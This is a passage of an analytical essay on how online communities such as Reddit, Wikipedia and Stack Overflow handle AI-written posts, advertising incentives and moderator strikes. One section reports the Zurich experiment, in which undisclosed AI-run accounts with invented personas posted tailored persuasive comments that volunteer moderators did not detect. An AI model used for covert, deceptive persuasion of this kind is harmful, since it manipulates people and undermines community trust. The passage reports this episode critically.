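Moderators were already making both complaints in the summer of 2023, when Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed fifteen of them for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2025). A moderator of r/AskHistorians, a subreddit known for long, sourced answers, said people could post AI text faster than volunteers could assess it. Moderators of five of the largest subreddits described large numbers of automated posts or attempts to sway opinion. One problem was karma-farming, in which automated accounts post constantly to build the reputation they need to meet a subreddit's entry requirements. Ten of the fifteen objected to AI text, however accurate, because their communities existed for people to talk to each other.

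The interviews don't show how typical these worries were, because the researchers looked for subreddits that restricted AI text. In their survey of subreddit rules that summer, 4% of all subreddits had a rule about AI, but 20% of the largest 1% did. Some of the moderators interviewed were fairly relaxed. Seven said the volume of AI text had fallen once their community made its rules clear, and only three said AI had increased their workload.

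The trouble for moderators in 2026 is AI-written text that reads well and cites real sources. Their earlier complaints about clumsy prose and invented references now look dated. *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports a discussion held by Wiki Education, which helps university classes write Wikipedia articles. Sage Ross, its technology chief, said that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to match particular claims to particular sources. An art historian on the panel said that whenever a detector had flagged student text, he had found this kind of failure in it.

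*維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (林, 2026) describes an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* with AI-written paragraphs that cited real German and French works. Neither work was relevant, and the French one was about a different creature. To find this out, a volunteer had to locate both works and read enough German and French to see what they were about. Ross added that editors used to judge a stranger partly by whether the writing was coherent and showed knowledge of the subject. That shortcut saved a great deal of checking, but it no longer works.

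### What the sites forbid

Stack Overflow's moderators banned AI-written answers on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT came out. Newcomers had been pasting in its output to collect points quickly, often without testing it. The moderators called the ban temporary, but it became a standing policy. In May 2023 the company told them to stop suspending people on suspicion of using AI, a decision that set off a strike. The moderators thought the company was accusing them of trusting unreliable detectors and driving newcomers away. They replied that they relied mainly on their own judgement of the posts.

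Some evidence supported the company's worry about participation. Lloyd and colleagues cite a study finding that banning generative AI on Stack Exchange reduced both the number and the quality of questions and answers. On Stack Overflow, at least, the ban's effects are hard to separate from ChatGPT's other effects, because the ban came within a week of ChatGPT's release. The finding still counts against the assumption that a ban removes the bad posts and leaves the rest unchanged.

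English Wikipedia tightened its rules in stages. In August 2025 editors let administrators delete certain AI-written articles without the usual week of discussion. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that if people can produce bogus text quickly, volunteers need a way to delete it just as quickly. That November Wikipedia added a short guideline against using AI to generate new articles from scratch. The guideline did not cover adding AI-written paragraphs to an existing article, which left a large gap.

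Wikipedia's current rule dates from 20 March 2026 and prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content". *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* (404 Media) quotes both the rule and an editor on how reports about AI had been overwhelming volunteers. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and a large majority backed the change. That turnout is small for a site of Wikipedia's size but normal for a policy debate there.

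Wikipedia still allows editors to use AI in two ways. They may ask a model to suggest improvements to their own prose and accept some of them after review, as long as the model adds no content of its own. They may also use one to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages, under a separate set of rules. On its page about large language models, Wikipedia calls this policy a "near-blanket ban" and asks that AI-assisted edits not add to other volunteers' maintenance work. The ban was still in force in late October 2026, when IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) covered it.

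Each Wikipedia language edition sets its own rules on AI-written text. Almost two-thirds of voters on German Wikipedia chose a comprehensive ban, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. Ukrainian Wikipedia followed in May 2026 with a rule close to the English one, though translators there must know both languages, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026).

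### The Zurich experiment

Such rules depend on somebody noticing when people break them. On r/changemyview, members post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post well over a thousand comments there without telling anyone. Some of the accounts had invented personas, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the other person's age, sex and politics from their past posts, so that they could tailor the argument to that person.

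The subreddit's rules banned undisclosed AI text. The researchers told its moderators about the experiment only after collecting the data, and the moderators told members in April 2025. Lloyd and colleagues note that members were outraged. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. Its draft had reported that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. That comparison is weak because the researchers did not control who wrote the human comments or which opinions they answered.

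The episode is better evidence about detection than about persuasion. Two of the fifteen people interviewed in 2023 were moderators of r/changemyview, and both were among the least worried about AI. One thought that AI would make trolling easier but that his team could usually recognise a troll. But the Zurich accounts behaved as the subreddit asks people to. They were polite, stayed on topic and argued well. Reddit said afterwards that its own systems had detected many of the accounts, using information about them that volunteers cannot see.

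### Why a detector score is weak evidence

Moderators who can't reliably recognize AI-written text themselves may use software that estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide*, advice from volunteers who remove such text, cites research in which heavy users of AI judged articles correctly about 90% of the time. The share of pages flagged by such a person that are AI-written also depends on how common AI text is, so it isn't necessarily 90%.

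Suppose 5% of new articles are AI-written, an earlier estimate for English Wikipedia that Wu and colleagues cite. Out of 1,000 articles, a judge who is right 90% of the time would catch 45 of the 50 written by AI, but she would also wrongly flag 95 of the 950 written by people. About two-thirds of her 140 flags would be against innocent editors. If she checked only pages she already had good reason to suspect, and half of those were AI-written, nine in ten of her flags would be correct. The same arithmetic applies to detection software, which is a good reason to look for other evidence before running the detector rather than after.

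AI-text detectors have improved. Lloyd and colleagues cite older research in which some did no better than chance or were biased against people writing in a second language, and one of their interviewees found that a tool flagged every poem it was given. Wiki Education tested a newer detector, Pangram, on years of student work, and it flagged nothing written before ChatGPT's release. That is impressive, though coursework is longer and more uniform than a newcomer's three-line answer.

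A detector can correctly identify AI text and still lead moderators to the wrong person. Some of the flags on Wiki Education's students came from AI text that was already in the articles they were editing. A score also can't show whether the writer checked the facts, which is what readers need to know, so English Wikipedia does not accept a high score as sufficient grounds for fast deletion, according to 林. Its volunteers compare claims with sources, look through the editor's other recent contributions and ask the editor what happened. The guideline, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), warns that some people write like a language model and that sanctions require more evidence than writing style.

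Falsely accusing a contributor of using AI harms someone who did the work. If a site wrongly suspends a careful contributor, it may lose years of answers, and others who see the suspension learn to write less fluently to avoid suspicion. However, an AI-written post that moderators miss can still be corrected later.

### The case for disclosed help

An r/AskHistorians moderator told Lloyd and colleagues that an expert on medieval Germany who writes poor English could reasonably write an answer in German and have ChatGPT translate it, since the thinking would still be the expert's own. Such an expert can give answers that nobody else could, but a total ban on AI-written text keeps them out or leads them to hide the translation.

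Disclosure would also help moderators check contributions. If contributors say which parts a model wrote and how they verified them, moderators can spend their ten minutes on those parts. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argued on the Wiki Education panel that without proper disclosure people will distrust each other much more. Spero has a commercial interest because he sells detectors, but the Zurich affair supports his argument.

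r/CryptoCurrency had a less encouraging experience. It first allowed partly AI-written posts as long as members disclosed the AI use. Many didn't, the quality of posts fell, and the community voted for a ban. Members who disclose AI use face extra scrutiny and perhaps some contempt, while those who hide it usually go unpunished, so the members who disclose are the ones who least need monitoring.

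A disclosure rule has to leave contributors better off admitting that they used AI than hiding it. Moderators could treat an error in labelled text as an ordinary mistake, correct it without penalty, and suspend only people who repeatedly post unchecked text and hide where it came from. Moderators would still have to catch those people, but they could do so by showing that the sources don't support the claims, which is easier than proving who or what wrote the text.

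## How do advertising and acquisition change what owners want from moderation?

Volunteer moderators judge a post by whether it helps the site's readers. Owners must also consider whether the page will bring in money, and from whom. They seldom overrule moderators on single posts, but they influence moderation through the tools they build, the rules they impose on everyone and the layout of the pages. Their source of income affects all three.

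### What a daily user earns for Reddit

Reddit took in $847 million from advertising between July and September 2026, when an average of 130.3 million people used it each day. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, takes these figures from the company's letter to shareholders. Dividing one by the other gives

$847 million ÷ 130.3 million ≈ $6.50 per daily user,

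or about seven cents a day. Reddit's own measure, average revenue per user, is slightly higher because it includes income other than advertising. EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* gives $6.18 for the second quarter, which is total revenue of $805 million divided by the same 130.3 million users. For the third quarter, with total revenue of $895 million, the equivalent is $6.87.

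An owner can raise advertising income in three ways, since

income = daily users × ads each one sees × price per ad.

Reddit's advertising revenue has lately grown mainly because the company earns more from each user. A year ago it had 116 million daily users and $549 million in advertising revenue, or $4.73 per user. Since then, the number of users has grown by 12% and revenue per user by 37%. Reddit credits both higher ad prices and more ads shown, but does not say how much each contributed.

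An owner paid by advertisers earns more when readers see more ads. A programmer who finds the fix for her decoding error in twenty seconds sees perhaps one ad, while someone who reads forty comments arguing about the fix sees several. The owner therefore gains from recommending another discussion at the bottom of the page and from putting ads between the comments. When a moderator merges two duplicate questions, the owner gains nothing that quarter and loses a page on which it could have shown ads. Good answers do bring people back to the site, but the income from those visits arrives later and is hard to trace to the moderator.

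The price of an ad depends on who sees it and what appears around it. The United States supplied $719 million of Reddit's $895 million in revenue. Users who log in or use the app bring in more than 80% of what the company earns from its audience, according to EconoTimes' *Reddit Revenue Rises 53% as Search Referrals Fall Further* (2026). If they made up half of the daily users, each would bring in at least four times as much as an anonymous visitor, on average. Visits from search engines are falling, and Reddit planned to test requiring people to log in to read the site in at least one country outside the United States before the end of 2026. It expects this to improve ad targeting and give it more control over its data, but warns that it could lose users.

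*The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, a 2021 study of wikis on the commercial host Wikia, gives a reason for caution. When the wikis' administrators began to require accounts for editing, the requirement kept out vandals, but most of the contributions it deterred were good ones. Reddit already requires an account to post, so its test concerns readers. Still, some future contributors start out as anonymous readers, and a login page would stop some of them before they had seen a reason to join.

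Ads can also use the posts themselves. PPC Land's *Reddit hits 116m users as Google search traffic remains flat* describes a format that inserts favourable Reddit conversations into advertisements. In a test with the games publisher Bethesda, people clicked on such ads 15% more often. The format gives Reddit a second way to earn money from praise for a product, but not from well-argued complaints, which are often more useful to buyers.

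### Why the source of income matters for moderation

Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, model an owner who moderates purely for profit. Each user has a position *x* between 0 and 1, which measures how extreme their posts are, and users are spread evenly along the scale. All users post, and they read whatever the owner leaves up. Posting is worth *α* × *x* to a user, so extreme users enjoy it most. Reading is worth *v*, minus some discomfort for every post more extreme than the reader's own.

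The owner chooses a cutoff *y* and deletes everything above it. The people who wrote the deleted posts leave. For those below the cutoff, the benefit of staying is

*U*(*x*) = *α* × *x* + *v* − (*y*² − *x*²) ÷ 2.

People stay on a site if its value to them is at least zero or, on a subscription site, at least as large as the fee. An owner funded by advertising earns a fixed sum for each person who stays, so it wants as many people as possible. An owner funded by subscriptions earns the fee multiplied by the number of people who pay it, so it also cares how much each person values the site.

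Suppose reading is worth *v* = 0.32 and posting brings no pleasure (*α* = 0). With no moderation, the mildest 60% of users find the site too unpleasant and leave, so 40% remain. If the owner deletes posts above 0.8, it loses the most extreme fifth of users. But the mildest user's discomfort falls to 0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32, exactly what reading is worth to him, so he stays, as does everyone else below the cutoff. The audience doubles to 80%. Deleting more would only lose people, so an owner funded by advertising stops there.

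A subscription-funded owner can't set the cutoff at 0.8, because the mildest user would then get no net benefit and would pay nothing. It does best with a cutoff of about 0.46 and a fee of about 0.21, which the remaining 46% are all willing to pay. The best cutoff for users as a group would be about 0.57 in this example, so the advertising-funded owner leaves up too much and the subscription-funded owner removes too much. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (2021), gives the general cutoffs as √(2*v*) under advertising and √(2*v*/3) under subscription.

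The result changes when people care more about posting than reading. As *α* rises, both owners eventually stop moderating, but the subscription-funded owner stops first because its fee has already driven away the mild users whom moderation would attract. Advertising therefore makes an owner more likely to moderate, but more lenient when it does.

Liu and colleagues checked this against 103 social media sites, paying people to read and grade each site's written policy. Only two sites did not moderate, and both relied mainly on subscriptions. Sites funded by advertising tended to have less restrictive policies. Both findings fit the model, but written policies reveal little about enforcement, and two sites are too few to draw conclusions about owners who don't moderate.

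Liu and colleagues find that more accurate moderation software, which volunteers often ask for, always benefits a subscription-funded owner but can shrink an advertising-funded owner's audience. When detection is unreliable, some extreme users stay because they expect part of what they write to survive, and advertisers pay to reach them as they do other users. Better detection would remove them. An advertising-funded owner might therefore be slow to improve its tools even if doing so cost nothing.

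### Where a knowledge site departs from the model

On a knowledge site, most moderation concerns duplicates, spam and poor questions rather than extreme posts. The model can cover some of this if *x* measures how careless a question is. People with careless questions gain a lot from posting because they want free help, but careful members dislike reading those questions. An advertising-funded owner would then prefer looser standards than the site's most dedicated members do. Stack Exchange's proposal to let people vote without first earning points, which members resisted, fits that pattern, though advertising is only part of the company's income.

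The model also treats everyone as both writer and reader, whereas knowledge sites depend on a small minority of writers. If an answer attracts 2,000 readers and each is worth Reddit's average of seven cents for the day, it brings in about $140. The true figure would be lower, because visitors from search engines are worth less than the average, but it would still far exceed the seven cents from the writer's own visit. An owner who deletes a contributor's posts can therefore lose all the readers that person would have attracted, rather than the one member of the audience that the model assumes.

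The owner in the model sets the cutoff itself, but on Reddit and Wikipedia volunteers set much of it, and they can refuse to apply a standard they dislike. An owner that wants more posts to stay up has to persuade them, replace them or change the software so that their decisions matter less.

### What advertisers, donors and employers want

Liu and colleagues' advertisers pay the same for every user, whatever appears next to the ad. Real advertisers are fussier. Madio and Quinn (2024), in *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, include the damage that "unsafe" content, meaning legal material that could embarrass a brand, does to an advertiser. In their notation, an advertiser gains

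*r* × *n* − *λ* × *θ*(*m*) − *p*,

where *n* is the number of users, *r* the revenue from showing an ad to each of them, *θ*(*m*) the unsafe content left after moderation of strictness *m*, *λ* the damage it does and *p* the price of advertising. Stricter moderation reduces the damage but can also change *n*, as it drives away users who like the unsafe material and attracts those who don't.

On a subreddit where patients describe a drug's side effects, readers value frank accounts, but the drug's manufacturer does not want its ad beside them, and perhaps a hotel chain doesn't either. Madio and Quinn find that an owner removes too much when users are fairly indifferent to the unsafe content and advertisers would lose a lot from it. When users strongly like the content and advertisers lose little, the owner may not moderate at all. Patients care a lot about candid accounts, which gives those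 accounts some protection from removal. An owner can also leave the discussion up without ads, a compromise that the model doesn't include, but the subreddit then earns nothing and the owner has little reason to spend money on it.

Researchers have not settled whether removing offensive material drives users away. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials on the neighbourhood site Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. Reducing the amount of offensive content people saw made no significant difference to how often they visited, how much they read or how much they posted. In an experiment on an Indian platform, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), users saw 27% fewer toxic posts and their overall activity fell too. But the researchers had replaced personalised recommendations with random ones, which also made it harder for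 people to find posts they liked. Madio and Quinn cite a further experiment, on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, in which toxic content increased engagement. The Nextdoor trials best isolate the effect of filtering, and they suggest that some owners could remove more abuse without losing income. None of the three studies covers a site that people visit to get a question answered.

Other sources of income create different pressures, as the table sets out.

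| Who pays | What they want kept | What they want removed | What matters little to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | Discussions that attract likely buyers and keep them reading | Abuse, sexual material, scandal beside the brand | Whether a question gets a final answer |
| Donor | Reliable articles, including unflattering ones about companies | Errors, vandalism, disguised promotion | How long each reader stays |
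| Employer buying business software | Accurate, current answers that staff can reuse | Outdated advice; anything that exposes company secrets | How many strangers use the public site |

Donors come closest to wanting what Wikipedia's editors want, partly because most give small amounts and no single donor can demand a change to an article. Fundraising appeals can still cause conflict. In 2022, English Wikipedia's editors objected that the Wikimedia Foundation's planned donation banners misled readers about the site's finances, and the Foundation rewrote them.

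Employers who buy Stack Internal, Stack Overflow's private question-and-answer system, benefit from a good public archive because their programmers use it. But they would pay for Stack Internal even if newcomers had stopped posting publicly, so an owner with such customers has little reason to loosen the moderation rules to increase traffic.

Advertising can change what people write as well as what moderators remove. *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization* (Sun and Zhu, 2013) studied a programme that gave bloggers a share of advertising income. Among those who joined, the share of posts on popular subjects rose by about 13 percentage points, and roughly half of the increase came from a shift towards the stock market, celebrities and salacious material. The quality of their posts also rose relative to that of bloggers who hadn't joined. An encyclopedia that shared advertising income in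 this way might have excellent articles on popular subjects but neglect obscure ones.

### Stack Overflow and Reddit under new owners

Prosus agreed to buy Stack Overflow in June 2021 and completed the purchase that August. Joel Spolsky told members that the same staff would keep running the company under the same plan. At first they did, and the company hired rapidly in 2022, but it cut about 10% of its staff in May 2023 and 28% that October. The most visible commercial addition to the site was Collectives, sections where a company such as Google sponsors and helps curate questions about its own products. Stack Overflow launched them in June 2021, before the sale was complete, so Prosus is very unlikely to have designed them.

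Reddit changed a lot before it had public shareholders. In June 2023 it cut about 5% of its staff, and the next month it began charging outside apps for access, the decision behind that year's protests. In September it removed most users' option to refuse ads based on their activity on the site. When it listed its shares in March 2024, it set some aside for active users and moderators to buy at the offer price, which gave moderators who bought them a small financial interest in the advertising business.

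The listing also gave management a public target. Steve Huffman later described an adjusted profit margin of 40% as "a profitability goal we set at our IPO", in a letter quoted by PPC Land's *Reddit reaches 116 million daily users with 585m revenue in Q3*. This measure excludes interest, taxes, depreciation and share-based pay. Reddit reached the target in the third quarter of 2025, and its margin was 44.9% a year later. Investors also watch user numbers closely. Insider Monkey's *Reddit's Ad Sales Grew 54% as U.S. Daily Users Fell* reports that advertising sales grew 54% in the third quarter of 2026, but Reddit's shares dropped 29.2% after it warned that its daily audience could shrink by more than a tenth.

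Several rule changes after Reddit's listing made the site more predictable for advertisers. Since September 2024, moderators have needed the company's approval to make a public subreddit private or label it as adult, either of which can stop Reddit from selling ads on its pages. A year later, Reddit replaced the member count at the top of each subreddit with counts of weekly visitors and contributions, which are closer to what an advertiser buys. It also announced that one person could moderate at most five subreddits with over 100,000 weekly visitors. Members had long complained about a few people controlling many large forums, so some of them probably supported this limit. The limit also makes the company less vulnerable to any one moderator's actions.

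### Fandom and Yahoo Answers

Fandom hosts volunteer-written wikis about games, films and television, and sells ads on their pages. Jimmy Wales and Angela Beesley launched it as Wikicities in 2004 and renamed it Wikia in 2006. The investment firm TPG took control in 2018. *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (2014) points out that Wikia, unlike other commercial wiki hosts, accepted only public projects written by volunteers. Volunteers therefore produced all the content it sold ads around.

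The editors of Wikia's wiki on the game *World of Warcraft* left in 2010, when the company imposed a new page layout on every community. Because the text was under a share-alike licence, they could copy it to a rival host, which later operated as Gamepedia. Wikia, by then renamed Fandom, bought Gamepedia in December 2018 and over the next few years moved its wikis to Fandom's web address and design. The *Warcraft* editors left the company again in October 2023, a month after the *Minecraft* wiki. Editors in both communities complained about the amount of advertising, the layout and their lack of control over either.

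In a 2023 campaign, Fandom let an advertiser decide what an article said, which went further than crowding the page with ads. It replaced volunteers' text about Grimace, a McDonald's mascot, with promotional material for the restaurant chain.

After the most active editors left, Fandom kept the old pages online, and search engines kept sending readers to them. A small group makes the decision to move. *Laboratories of Oligarchy* found that as Wikia's wikis grew, authority became more concentrated, and established administrators added fewer new administrators. A departure shows that the core editors are unhappy, but it is weak evidence of what casual contributors think, because they may not have known there was a vote.

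Verizon, the telephone company that owned Yahoo Answers, announced in April 2021 that the site had become less popular and that it would move the resources elsewhere. It stopped new posts on 20 April and shut the site on 4 May. Members could request a copy of their own contributions, but Yahoo published no data dump from which they could rebuild the whole site. Volunteer archivists saved part of it. Verizon agreed to sell Yahoo to the investment firm Apollo in the same weeks, so it may have closed the site to prepare for the sale, but its stated reason is also plausible because the site had been declining for years.

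### The threat to leave

An owner may decide against selling advertising if it expects contributors to leave and take the text with them. In February 2002 Wikipedia belonged to Bomis, Jimmy Wales's internet company, which was short of money. Larry Sanger, whom Bomis employed to run the project, mentioned that the company might soon sell advertising on the site. Editors of the small Spanish edition objected, and several of them, led by Edgar Enyedy, copied its articles to a server at the University of Seville and founded Enciclopedia Libre. For about two years their version was larger than the Spanish Wikipedia.

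Wales said that Wikipedia would carry no ads, and within about a year and a half the site had moved from a .com to a .org address and belonged to a non-profit foundation. Enyedy later said the Spanish editors' departure had forced these changes. Wales has disputed this, and the editors also had grievances besides advertising, including their dependence on an American company. Their departure did at least show Bomis that the threat of editors leaving was real while it still risked losing the English edition, which would have been a far greater loss.

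Roughly, an owner gains from a new kind of ad if the income is greater than the chance that contributors will leave multiplied by the loss their departure would cause. If the ads would bring in $10 million and the owner sees a one in ten chance of losing $60 million, the expected loss is $6 million, so the owner runs the ads. If the chance rises to one in five, the expected loss is $12 million, and the owner doesn't run them. Contributors can therefore influence the decision without leaving, as long as the owner believes they might.

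*q* depends on whether contributors have permission to copy the text, somewhere to put it and enough colleagues willing to move at the same time. Wikipedia's licence lets its editors copy the text, and specialised hosts now offer game wikis somewhere to move. Reddit's members have no general right to copy a subreddit, so a community that leaves has to start without its old posts. Large communities also find it harder to move together. A dozen people could move the Spanish encyclopedia in 2002, but today they would have to persuade thousands of editors and then wait for readers to find the new site.

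### Is the new owner to blame?

Many of Stack Overflow's problems began before Prosus bought it. Questions had been falling since 2014. In June 2019, members noticed an ad running code of a kind used to identify visitors' devices. That autumn, the company dismissed a volunteer moderator in a dispute that led others to resign, and in January 2020 two long-serving community managers lost their jobs. *The commercialization of volunteer contributions in digital platforms* (Lee, 2025) reports that the company had raised $153 million in venture capital by the time of the sale. Those investors expected a sale or a stock-market listing from the start. Prosus therefore took over a company that was already looking for ways to earn more from its members' work.

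The later changes are just as hard to attribute. ChatGPT appeared fifteen months after the purchase, and many technology companies that had kept the same owner also cut staff in 2023. Reddit's charges for outside apps came before its listing, though the prospect of the listing probably influenced them. A buyer may also choose a site because it is growing, or an owner may sell one because it is failing, and in both cases the trend could continue whoever owns it.

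Lee provides one of the few controlled comparisons. The Huffington Post, an American news site, relied heavily on unpaid writers when AOL bought it for $315 million in 2011. Lee used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one, and found that the announcement of the sale significantly reduced article submissions. The fall was concentrated among unpaid contributors, and among those who worked elsewhere as professional journalists.

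That result is surprising because the sale promised contributors a bigger audience. Arianna Huffington, the site's co-founder, told them the only real change they would notice was "more people reading what you wrote," according to Benton Institute's *HuffPo Contributors Would Like a Share*. Editors of Chinese Wikipedia wrote less when their audience shrank, so if audience size had been the contributors' main concern, they should have written more. Lee concludes that contributors withdrew because they felt the company had broken the community's norms, not because of the acquisition itself. Journalists could also put a price on an article more easily than most people, which may have made the $315 million sale price harder to ignore.

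The Huffington Post sale is only one case, and it involved opinion columns rather than programming answers. The Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu had a different experience when it began letting contributors charge admission to live talks in 2016. A study by Jing Wang, Kai-Lung Hui and a co-author, summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), found that this paid feature increased free contributions without lowering their quality. Zhihu's contributors received the money and could use free answers to advertise their talks, whereas at the Huffington Post the money went to the owners. How an owner divides the income may matter more than whether there is any, but the two cases differ in so many other ways that they can only suggest this.

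A better test would follow several sites through a sale and compare them with similar sites that kept their owners. Fandom's purchase of Gamepedia is a starting point, since it affected many wikis at once while others stayed on independent hosts. Researchers would need to compare editors' activity and moderators' decisions before and after each wiki moved to the new design.

### The owners' case

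Owners can reply that their critics take the site's existence for granted. CodeProject had millions of members and still had to stop accepting articles. Reddit lost $91 million in 2023, eighteen years after it was founded. Investors had paid for its servers because they expected advertising to cover the cost eventually. It did, and Reddit reported a net profit of $530 million for 2025.

Advertising also keeps the pages free. A subscription would exclude many students, people in poorer countries and anyone who needs only one answer, and some of them would have become contributors. Advertisers' demands can also help volunteers, because a company that must keep abuse away from their brands has a reason to employ engineers who catch spam and coordinated harassment before a moderator sees them.

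This justifies earning enough to run and improve the site, but not every additional ad. Reddit made a net profit of $283 million in the third quarter of 2026, and early that year its board authorised up to $1 billion in share buybacks. At that level of profit, an owner can afford to leave an awkward discussion without ads or pay for tools that will never raise income. A small host with thin margins has less choice. Even wiki.gg, which took in the departing *Warcraft* editors, funds itself with advertising, though it shows fewer ads than their previous host.

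## What happens when volunteers and owners fall out?

Volunteers who dislike an owner's decision can leave, as the *Warcraft* editors did, or stay and try to change it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Voice covers anything from a polite question to a public campaign. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people trying voice when they could already do better elsewhere. It gives an owner time to correct a mistake, but people lose it if complaining never makes a difference.

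If leaving is very easy, the members who care most about quality tend to go first, and those who remain are less likely to complain.

Strikers withdraw their work, as people who leave do, but they also say what would bring them back. Wu and colleagues cite Hirschman's view that strikes lie on the border between exit and voice, and that people often strike when they have no good alternative to move to.

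Volunteers who strike lose no wages, so they can hold out for months. But they damage something they care about, because spam piles up on pages they have spent years tidying. An employees' strike often ends when one side runs short of money, while a volunteers' strike can fade as people find other hobbies.

### A dismissal in 2019

On 27 September 2019 Stack Exchange removed Monica Cellio as a moderator of six of its sites. The company accused her of violating a new code of conduct, which included rules about pronouns, before it had published the text. *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* (2023) reports that an employee then emailed a reporter about her supposed violation. About twenty moderators distanced themselves from the site. Earlier in September the company had also moved members' existing posts to a newer Creative Commons licence without asking them. *Firing mods and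 forced relicensing*, a protest on the company's policy forum, called the licence change probably illegal and complained of erratic behaviour.

In October Stack Exchange apologised, admitted that it had lost many members' trust and promised a clear process for removing and reinstating moderators. Cellio raised $25,314 for legal action before the two sides reached an agreement in December. Slashdot's *Stack Exchange Apologizes, Offers 'Possible Reinstatement' To Moderator Removed Over Pronouns Policy* quotes a statement in which the company said she had not acted maliciously and that it regretted naming her to the press. The company invited her to apply for reinstatement, but she had concerns about the new process and didn't apply.

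According to a moderator who later joined the strike, the company had also promised moderators in writing that they could comment on new policies before they took effect. It broke that promise in 2023 when it announced its unpopular AI policy without consulting them.

### One policy in two versions

On 29 May 2023 the company posted its new policy on AI-written answers where only moderators could read it. Moderators could treat a post as AI-written only if its author freely admitted it or if it contained an obvious leftover, such as ChatGPT's statement of its knowledge cutoff date. They had to ignore or decline reports based on detection software or intuition.

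The public version, a day later, mentioned a very strict standard of evidence for suspending people but did not define it. According to one moderator, staff told moderators privately that they could not delete suspected AI posts either. Ordinary members could easily think moderators were still removing such posts, and the moderators were not free to correct them.

Stack Exchange (2023) released the private text in late July, and it included some evidence for the company's concern. In the company's test, detectors wrongly flagged 32% of posts that members had written before ChatGPT came out. Members in Pakistan received 3.6 times as many suspensions for AI use as expected from their share of activity, while members in the United States received 0.6 times as many. The company blamed bias against people who write English as a second language. Members replied that people in some countries might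 use ChatGPT more, which would produce the same figures. A moderator on strike added that the company could not point to one confirmed wrongful suspension.

The company had found a possible injustice and had good reason to investigate it. But neither the company nor the moderators could settle the question alone, because only the company knew which countries members lived in and only the moderators knew why they had suspended each person.

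### Nine weeks without moderators

Moderators began organising on 1 June in a private channel on Discord, a chat service that Stack Exchange doesn't control. On 5 June they published an open letter and stopped work. They wanted the company to withdraw the policy, publish the private version and consult them about future changes. Volunteers who ran SmokeDetector, a program that finds spam across the network, took it offline.

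Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026), in *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, count 125 moderators among the signatories. The network had 541 moderators, so just under a quarter signed, along with hundreds of other members. The low share prompted a discussion called *Why has only a minority of SE moderators indicated their support* (2023). But even a minority could do a lot of damage, depending on which sites they moderated. One moderator told Wu and colleagues that smaller sites could cope for five days without moderators, whereas Stack Overflow's queues would fill immediately. Scholtz and colleagues found that members closed noticeably fewer questions during the strike. Readers probably noticed less, because the old answers stayed online. In early July one member wrote that he had seen no sign of the strike outside the policy forum.

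On 7 June a member reported that the latest data dump was missing. Two days later, according to *The data dump diversion* (2023), a recently laid-off database administrator explained that the company had switched off the quarterly upload on 28 March on the orders of its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar. The company said it wanted "guardrails" against AI companies first, but DevClass pointed out that the licence allows anyone to copy the posts, even commercially.

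Members discovered the missing dump after the strike had begun, so it can't have been the original cause. But it gave the strikers a second grievance, one that mattered to people who had never moderated. A former community manager told Wu and colleagues that many contributors accepted that the company would make money from the data, but objected when it stopped sharing the data with researchers and the public.

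According to a striking moderator, the company asked for talks after the press covered the strike. Three elected representatives met three members of staff on a Discord server that neither side ran alone, and they announced an agreement on 2 August. Moderators could again remove AI-written posts if they found one strong sign of AI use or several weaker ones. Both sides kept the list of signs secret so that people couldn't use it to avoid detection. The company promised to keep the data dumps free. It also agreed to give moderators at least seven working days to comment on any binding policy for the whole network, and to stop ordering action against members under private policies.

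In polls on Discord, moderators voted 50 to 0 to end the strike, and the wider community voted 130 to 7 in favour. The strike ended on 7 August. Stack Exchange's head of community apologised to moderators who had read the private policy as an accusation of racism, though the agreement did not require him to.

In *Reshaping platform governmentality*, Renard, Laaksonen and colleagues (2026) conclude that the strike changed the site's moderation procedures and technology. For instance, the company agreed to warn people about the AI ban when they pasted text into the answer box.

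The improvement in relations did not last as long. In April 2024 one of Stack Overflow's 27 elected moderators complained in *How to fix Stack Overflow* (2024) that the company kept announcing badly planned features while leaving long-standing requests unanswered. That July the company stopped uploading the dumps to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. Members had to log in and download them site by site, after acknowledging that the files were not for training language models. One commenter on Stack Exchange (2024) objected that this made the posts much harder to preserve if the company failed. The dumps were still free, so the company had kept the main part of its promise, but it had changed the terms within a year.

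### Did AI cause the strike?

Wu and colleagues analysed 2,070 messages from the policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former members, moderators and staff. They conclude that the AI policy set off the strike, but members had lost trust in the company long before. Interviewees repeatedly mentioned Cellio's dismissal, vague announcements and neglected moderation tools. A former community manager stopped talking to members because it had become so unclear what they could be told. One former moderator thought the same AI problem in 2015 would have caused some trouble but no strike.

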